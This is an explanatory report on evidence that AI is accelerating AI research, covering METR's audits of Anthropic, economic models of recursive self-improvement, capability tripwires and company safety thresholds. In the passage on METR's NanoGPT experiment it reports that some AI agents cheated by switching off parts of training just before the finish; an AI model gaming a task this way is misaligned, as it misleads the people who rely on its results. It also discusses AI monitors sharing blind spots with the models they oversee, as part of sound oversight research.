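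Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have been counted as answering no.

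Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

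METR had other objections to the survey. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. The survey also told staff that it would help the company rule a higher danger level in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

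METR also pointed out a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. It said that AI systems could speed up progress enormously just by running every experiment and analysing the results, even if people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found no such ability, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a whole field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report gave readers too little reason to believe it.

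Anthropic's response, as METR describes it, was limited. METR expected the company to clarify that one person had never answered and that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the tools, so it dropped two objections from its updated review. The problems with the broad answer categories and the gap in the argument remained. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. It also recommended measurements that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of new training methods.

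Wording was again a problem in Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could easily have thought the factor was well below 2. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

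### How much to trust each kind of evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how much an outsider has to take on trust, from most to least.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company statement | Whether it fits the company's other statements | The records, the definitions and the number of failed attempts |
| Outside audit with redactions | The auditor's independence and reasoning | The removed evidence, and the choice of what to remove |
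| Published method | Whether the comparison was fair as described | That the company did what it describes and left nothing out |
| Open replication | The whole result, by repeating it | Very little, for the models that others can train |

The order of the middle two could easily be reversed. A published method lets anyone find flaws in the comparison, but a company that wanted to mislead could describe an experiment it had never run or leave out experiments that failed. An auditor that sees the original records can catch both. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, though heavily redacted, is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own statements.

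The value of an audit also depends on who controls its publication. Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing the February review, but it didn't use that right and redacted nothing. If companies can suppress unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, just as the best of ten training runs looks better than all ten together. METR had permission to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact parts of a review but not block its publication.

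Open replication ranks highest but applies least directly to the leading models. A university can repeat a rubric experiment on a model with 8 billion weights, but the result may not hold in a model a hundred times larger. In the most convincing case, the company would publish its method, other laboratories would replicate it on small models, and an auditor would confirm from the records that the company used the same method on its largest model and reported every attempt.

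### How much proof for which decision?

Very few decisions require that much proof. If taking some step costs $C$ and would prevent harm worth $H$ when a claim is true, the step is worthwhile if the probability $p$ that the claim is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

As a hypothetical example, an audit that costs $5 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 0.5% chance of being true. Halting training, at a cost of $4 billion, to prevent $8 billion of harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%.

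The three-point lead in the worked example can therefore be useful even though it proves nothing. If there was no prior reason to favour either kind of grading, the lead makes it about 86% likely that the model's grading is at least slightly better. That is ample reason to pay for more training runs or to let an auditor see the records, but little reason to halt training, because slightly better grading in one run is far from a process in which each model improves the next.

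This rule's weakness is that nobody knows $H$. Someone who thinks self-improving AI could kill everyone will set $H$ so high that even a tiny probability justifies a halt, while someone who finds that fanciful will want near-certainty. Better evidence about grading won't settle that disagreement. False alarms also do harm beyond the lost time, because a company that has halted twice over random noise will be slower to halt a third time.

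A stronger objection is that by the time strong evidence arrives, it may be too late to act on it. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, a year spent on replication allows what used to be two years of progress. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic added an admission to the documents for its share sale on 2 November. The company said that it had previously failed to detect a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and that this could happen again. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that by the 10 November version, the company was treating its threshold for dramatic acceleration as reached. In August, it had said that its models had not yet reached that threshold.

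Outside experts were surprised too. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's productivity trials are a further warning that waiting can make measurement harder, because by the second trial so many programmers depended on AI that the method no longer gave reliable results.

This is a good argument against demanding strong proof before doing anything, but it doesn't show that weak evidence is enough for every step. Companies can take the less burdensome steps early and reserve the more burdensome ones for stronger evidence. This approach can be applied to the measures that Rediff attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: risk assessments that cover internal models, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies, a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor,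 and a power for governments to pause training. Only the power to pause training needs strong evidence about a particular company.

The compulsory wait requires no proof of self-improvement, because it would apply to every new frontier model. It also gives people time to gather evidence. Anthropic has committed to a wait of 14 days, while Amodei's essay proposes 60 to 90. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar check would fit within 90 days but not within 60 or 14. A company could shorten the check by agreeing on the held-out test with an auditor before training starts and logging each grading attempt as it happens. The auditor would then have most of the records on the first day of the wait.

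## When would AI contributions to AI development feed on themselves?

Suppose an AI system finds an improvement to the training of its successor, worth one unit of progress. The successor then finds a further improvement worth 0.6 units, the next model finds one worth 0.36, and so on. The total is

$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5.$$

The process can die out even if AI improves AI at every step. If each gain produces another 0.6 times as large, the total approaches 2.5 times the first gain. If each gain instead produces another 1.1 times as large, the total grows without limit, reaching about 16 times the first gain after ten gains and 57 times after twenty.

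A company could therefore reach even the sixth milestone, where a model trained with better grading becomes a better grader itself, without starting runaway progress. The second gain might be much smaller than the first, and the third smaller again.

Feedback that dies out can still make progress permanently faster. If new chips and staff add one unit of progress in every round, and each unit leads to a shrinking series of further gains, progress settles at 2.5 times the pace that chips and staff would produce alone. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 0.5 would double the pace, so we can't tell from the roughly doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic whether the ratio has passed 1. Above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped buying chips and hiring people.

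### Automated researchers on a fixed set of chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI systems could do all the research work at an AI company. They hold hardware constant, so any further progress must come from better software.

In the simplest example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But the researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many more it takes.

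| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows down in the first case and speeds up in the second. Taken literally, the second example gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. Physical limits would stop progress before then, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to be just above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

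The dividing line is a doubling of the papers needed each time. Eth and Davidson express this as $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If each doubling of software takes $m$ times as much work as the last, then

$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln m},$$

which gives 0.63 for the first case and 1.7 for the second. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1.

Historical data give a central estimate for $r$ of 1.4 in image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 in computer chess. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that $r$ is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because some past discoveries may have depended on the growth in researchers' computing power at the time. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

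Even in the slower outcome, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year if the first doubling after full automation took a month and $r$ were 0.7.

### How strong is the feedback now?

AI systems can't yet do all the research, so the feedback may currently be much weaker than in Eth and Davidson's scenario. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate its present strength by multiplying three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if

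$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1.$$

- $g_A/g_R$ is the return to research: the growth rate of training efficiency (the same ability for less computing power) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
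- 6.5 is roughly how many points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

The condition therefore holds only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/6.5$, meaning that each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

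For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9% per point. Multiplying 0.087, the unrounded figure, by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of about 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the example that dies out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be strengthening. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true strength lower still.

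The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, which don't all measure quite the same thing. The table shows how the required gain changes if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
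| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so it is better evidence about the whole period since early 2025 than about the newest models. If the uplift had risen from 2 to 4 over just the last four points, for example, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

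Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less reassuring result by asking where the trends lead rather than how strong the feedback is today. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to grow fast enough. If AI doesn't gain new capabilities, the tasks left to people delay everything else. As it does gain them, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so efficiency has to rise too.

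For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, to get a return of 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45. Both are above 1, but the range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The draws reflect disagreements between published estimates, and his model leaves out computing power for experiments and training.

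The two results can both be right. Tadepalli's return of 1.07 is almost the same as Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1. The results differ because Cunningham and colleagues multiply their return by AI's present contribution to research, which is still limited, while Tadepalli considers what happens as AI takes over nearly all the tasks.

### A turning point that is hard to see

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder:

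$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

$a$ is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing reduced the effect. $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after losses in evaluation, integration and training. $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when $R$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

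Burtsev argues that this turning point need not fall at any particular level of capability. In one of his scenarios, $a$ is 3 and capability is measured from 0 (today's systems) to 1 (the limit of the current approach to AI).

| Capability | Fraction that survives, $\chi$ | Difficulty, $\sigma$ | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

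$R$ first rises because more of AI's work reaches the next system, then falls because good ideas become scarce. A much more capable system ends up with almost the same $R$ as today's. A new approach could open up more ideas and push $R$ above 1 again. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and says existing evidence can't separately identify $a$, $\chi$ and $\sigma$.

The delay before a gain feeds back into development limits how fast the process can grow. If $R$ is 1.1 and a development cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by at most $1.1^2$, or 21% a year, however many chips the company adds. With a three-month cycle, the limit is $1.1^4$, or 46%. Self-amplifying progress could therefore look ordinary at first. A company could also progress quickly with $R$ below 1 by spending much more on research.

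Looking at one laboratory at a time can also miss the turning point. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to another gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and, through published papers or staff who change jobs, one 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory's own feedback would die out, but together they have a ratio of 1.1, so their gains would grow. Burtsev's general result covers any number of laboratories.

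### The case for a fizzle

All of these models allow for research getting harder, which nobody disputes. Sceptics think it gets harder faster than AI's contributions grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe the sceptics' best direct evidence, a METR experiment of July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed.

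This seriously undermines the idea that a company can simply run more copies of the same agent. It is weaker evidence about feedback across generations, because a better model may find improvements that its predecessor missed. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with successive models to see whether the plateau moves. The agents' curve also came from a single run on one task.

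Progress could also stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two necessary steps in building a model each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement in the same step only lowers it to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

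The other main objection is that extra AI researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. But if experiments have to grow along with the best models to remain useful, these gains may not be enough.

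In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how readily companies substitute between researchers and computing power when prices change. An estimate above 1 means extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, and an estimate near 0 means they can't.

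When Whitfill and Wu counted computing power directly, the estimate was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion is possible under the first result but very unlikely under the second. Neither result deserves much confidence, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing.

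Long training runs are less of an obstacle if they keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits within 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but the company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of improving models.

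### Where grading fits

Grading has the clearest place in Burtsev's model. He writes that even a highly autonomous research process can have a low $\chi$ if its outputs fail evaluation. This suggests that better automated grading would raise $\chi$, because good ideas would no longer wait for a reviewer or get lost among bad ones. If $a$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 2, raising $\chi$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase $R$ from 0.75 to 1.05. Faster grading could also shorten the development cycle.

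A lenient grader would let flawed work through as well, so a company counting accepted improvements would overestimate its feedback.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, grading enters mainly through data. They suggest AI systems could help design reinforcement learning environments, easing a possible shortage of good training material. By inference, reliable grading of open-ended research could also prolong a growth spurt by letting AI help with steps that take a lot of resources to check.

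Eth and Davidson start from a system that already handles testing along with the rest of the research, so they don't treat grading as a separate obstacle. Their scenario can therefore begin only if the system is good at judging research.

Better grading could count as either of Tadepalli's two kinds of progress, because training with it might let AI do new tasks or do familiar tasks better, which he counts as efficiency. Doing familiar tasks better would matter more if he is right that efficiency is the tighter constraint.

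An AI grader could save computing time if it reliably identified hopeless experiments before anyone ran them. But it wouldn't supply more chips, and promising training methods would still need to be tested.

Other researchers consider evaluation more central. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that self-improvement might stall or degenerate if feedback and evaluation can't scale as fast as the systems they judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, suggests watching whether AI systems become reliable evaluators of open-ended research.

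*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the most general case, no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. Such a test becomes possible once the evaluation and the number of proposed improvements are limited, so the proof doesn't rule out self-improvement in practice. But the test then guarantees improvement only in the score being measured, which may not be what people care about.

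### What an observer would have to measure

Outsiders can estimate some of the quantities in these models, but have little or no data on the ones that describe the feedback most directly.

| Quantity | What is available |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Public estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, with poor data on training since 2024 |
| Growth in research staff | Outside estimates of total headcount, about 2 to 3 times a year |
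| Computing power used to run AI researchers | No public figures for its share of research spending |
| Capability gained from greater efficiency | A fairly good estimate, if efficiency helps small and large models equally |
| Research productivity gained from greater capability | Surveys and company reports, but no direct measurement |
| Fraction of AI's contributions that reach the next system | No direct estimate; Burtsev assumes a curve |
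| Delay before a gain returns | Burtsev assumes half a year |
| Rate at which research gets harder | Indirect estimates from past progress |
| Transfer of gains between companies | No direct estimate; Burtsev uses invented values |

In Tadepalli's model, knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

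The link between capability and research productivity is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises researchers' productivity. To learn whether computing power is the bottleneck, companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, perhaps using AI agents for the labour to save money. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but if managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, that would support the sceptics.

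## How do these indicators compare with tripwires based on capability?

Even with better measurements of the feedback, a company would still have to decide how to respond. With a capability-based tripwire, it makes part of that decision in advance by tying a specific response to a specific test result. Suppose a company promises stronger security once a model can do a junior researcher's work, which it might define as scoring 80% on a set of 50 research tasks. If the next model scores 84%, the company must protect the model's weights better before using it any further.

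Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, developed this idea in 2024 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He framed tripwires as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. His candidates for tripwires included the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research.

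Indicators such as the six milestones don't commit anyone to a response, so someone still has to decide what follows.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each set two thresholds for self-improvement, one for what a model can do and another for how fast progress is going. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

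| Company | Ability threshold | Results threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | An AI agent does research better than human scientists | A new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
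| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The company makes two years' progress in one, plausibly in large part because of AI |

Only the ability thresholds are tripwires in Karnofsky's sense, because a developer could test a model for them before using it. The results thresholds are outcome indicators that trigger a response. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This level measures uplift, so whether a model reaches it depends on how people use the model as well as on what the model can do.

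The responses differ in strength. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for stronger security at High. At Critical, the company would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Google DeepMind's framework calls for tighter security against theft of the model and a review of its safeguards. Anthropic's policy lists plans instead of requiring a halt.

The model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, lists both thresholds as "CCL not reached", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service. CCL stands for critical capability level, the company's term for a threshold. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind will report crossing a threshold by the end of 2027.

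OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", but the intern is a research goal and not a level in its framework, so OpenAI was not declaring that it had crossed a threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, judged that GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November were unlikely to pose catastrophic risks through self-improvement. OpenAI's current models are much more capable, so those judgements are weak evidence about them.

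*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is close to replacing its research staff. But on 10 November the company declared that it had met its results threshold.

### Tests that models outgrow

A capability threshold is only as useful as the test for it, and tests have been getting too easy for models. CORE-Bench, for example, checks whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. A test like that can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

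METR's time horizon was meant to last longer because it measures the length of task a model can complete, which has no fixed maximum. In practice, the longest tasks in the collection limit what it can measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

A simplified calculation shows what happens near that limit. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours and solves a share $p$ of them. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, its 50% time horizon is

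$$h = 16 \times \frac{p}{1-p} \text{ hours}.$$

| Tasks solved out of 10 | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 24 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

Going from five successes to six raises the estimate by half, but going from eight to nine more than doubles it. METR fits its curve to many tasks of different lengths but has the same difficulty when a model rarely fails.

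Understanding AI reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks could measure. A company with a tripwire at 40 hours could not have determined from either result whether to act.

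METR responded in November with an article by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title says that research-related abilities "are getting harder to measure". The article's longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but Newsroom America reports that the times people would need for them are estimates, which are less reliable than measurements. If METR estimates that a task would take a person 80 hours and it would actually take 40, a model that completes it will look twice as capable as it is.

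The article's judgement tasks address a different problem. A model can do well on every checkable task and still have poor judgement. The models' failure to design useful tests suggests that this problem is real. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations of AI-written papers, welcomed the change but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed.

### A 52-fold speed-up and a 1.5% improvement

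Some tests have no obvious ceiling because they measure how much a model can improve something. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

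That is probably clear evidence of superhuman ability on this task. But the figure of 52 depends partly on how slow the original code was, and it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as the researcher, who might have gone well beyond 4 with another week. Anthropic's staff chose the goal and the checks, so the task doesn't test whether Claude can decide what is worth improving.

METR's expenditure horizon, published in July 2026, gives a very different impression of a similar skill. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is better value, and above it people are. If people pay a cost $k$ for each 1% of improvement and an agent achieves a gain of $G(E)$ per cent after spending $E$, the horizon is the positive value of $E$ at which

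$$G(E) = \frac{E}{k}.$$

METR used this measure in the NanoGPT experiment that sceptics of runaway progress cite. The human comparison came from a "speedrun", a contest in which volunteers try to train the model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 records had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, $k$ is about $2,500, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

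Each agent started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best agent kept pace with people only up to a gain of about 1.3%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most amounted to adjusting settings. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

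The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's test. Unoptimised code has many easy improvements left, whereas volunteers had already found most of them in the speedrun. The models also differ, since METR didn't test Mythos Preview. A tripwire based on Anthropic's task would have gone off long before one based on METR's, although both tasks are meant to measure skill at speeding up AI training.

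Either result could also mislead a company about what its staff can achieve with AI, because METR tested agents working alone. Staff can choose which ideas an agent pursues and stop it when it gets stuck.

Anthropic has tried to test judgement directly. It found 129 points in real work sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. It rated Opus 4.5's choice above the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The test is useful for comparing models, but not for comparing Claude with people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the person had done badly. Any mistakes by the AI grader would also affect a tripwire based on this test.

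### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The main test of a results threshold so far came in November 2026. Anthropic measures the doubling against a baseline that accounts for both the progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Zinner reports that AI automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

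On 2 November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Three days later METR published its findings and said it was plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already met the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because progress had roughly doubled and METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Her conclusion went further than that of METR's reviewers, but the two are compatible because she was considering the evidence up to October and they were considering July.

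Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to help individual researchers to double the pace of the whole company. A model improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If these add $g_s$ and $g_c$ to its yearly growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_s+g_c)-g_c}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

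If computing power contributes 50% to 100% as much as better methods, the factor is 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, though both figures are very rough.

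Her case that Anthropic had already crossed the line depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared a recent rate of 29 points a year with an earlier rate of about 15, which it warned may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without much help from AI had been 18 points a year, for example, the ratio would be only 1.6.

The cause is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

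$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, including AI labour, and $K$ is computing power for research. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration leaves about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true figure is below half.

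This weakens the claim that AI alone doubled the pace, but probably doesn't change whether Anthropic met its threshold, because 44% could still be "a substantial part". It is also unclear how to divide the credit if Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had given its researchers more to test. The answer matters for policy, because Tadepalli thinks it favours regulations that restrict computing power for research.

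In a statement quoted by Chan and Huamani, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would "in the coming weeks" publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Anthropic gave its conclusion before that analysis, in the 10 November filing for its share sale. It wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

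The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's progress. Zinner found that by 12 November Anthropic had published no separate announcement of the decision in its newsroom or on its policy page, and still described further reports as forthcoming. The filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them.

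Cotra and Anthropic agreed that the company had met the threshold but gave different reasons. Anthropic's reason is harder to check, because outsiders have some evidence about past progress but almost none about the company's forecasts. Acting on a forecast is still sensible, because a company that waits until its benchmark scores prove a doubling will already have done the research that caused it.

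### What Anthropic did next

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic meant to have taken its main precautions by the time it reached the threshold, so the threshold is a deadline for those precautions as much as a trigger for new ones.

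Anthropic had finished at least one precaution in time. Its goal was to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for this and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The system could matter if faster progress produces dangerous models sooner, but it doesn't help people oversee AI-run research.

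The recording plan is more relevant, because it could show who wrote the grading for each training run. But it relies on AI to spot problems in what may be an enormous volume of AI-written work. If the monitoring model shares the blind spots of the models it monitors, it could miss the same mistakes as an AI grader.

The most widely reported measure was a delay of at least six weeks to the start of training for Anthropic's next model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced on 30 November that it had moved the start from November to January. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic will then review its progress and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

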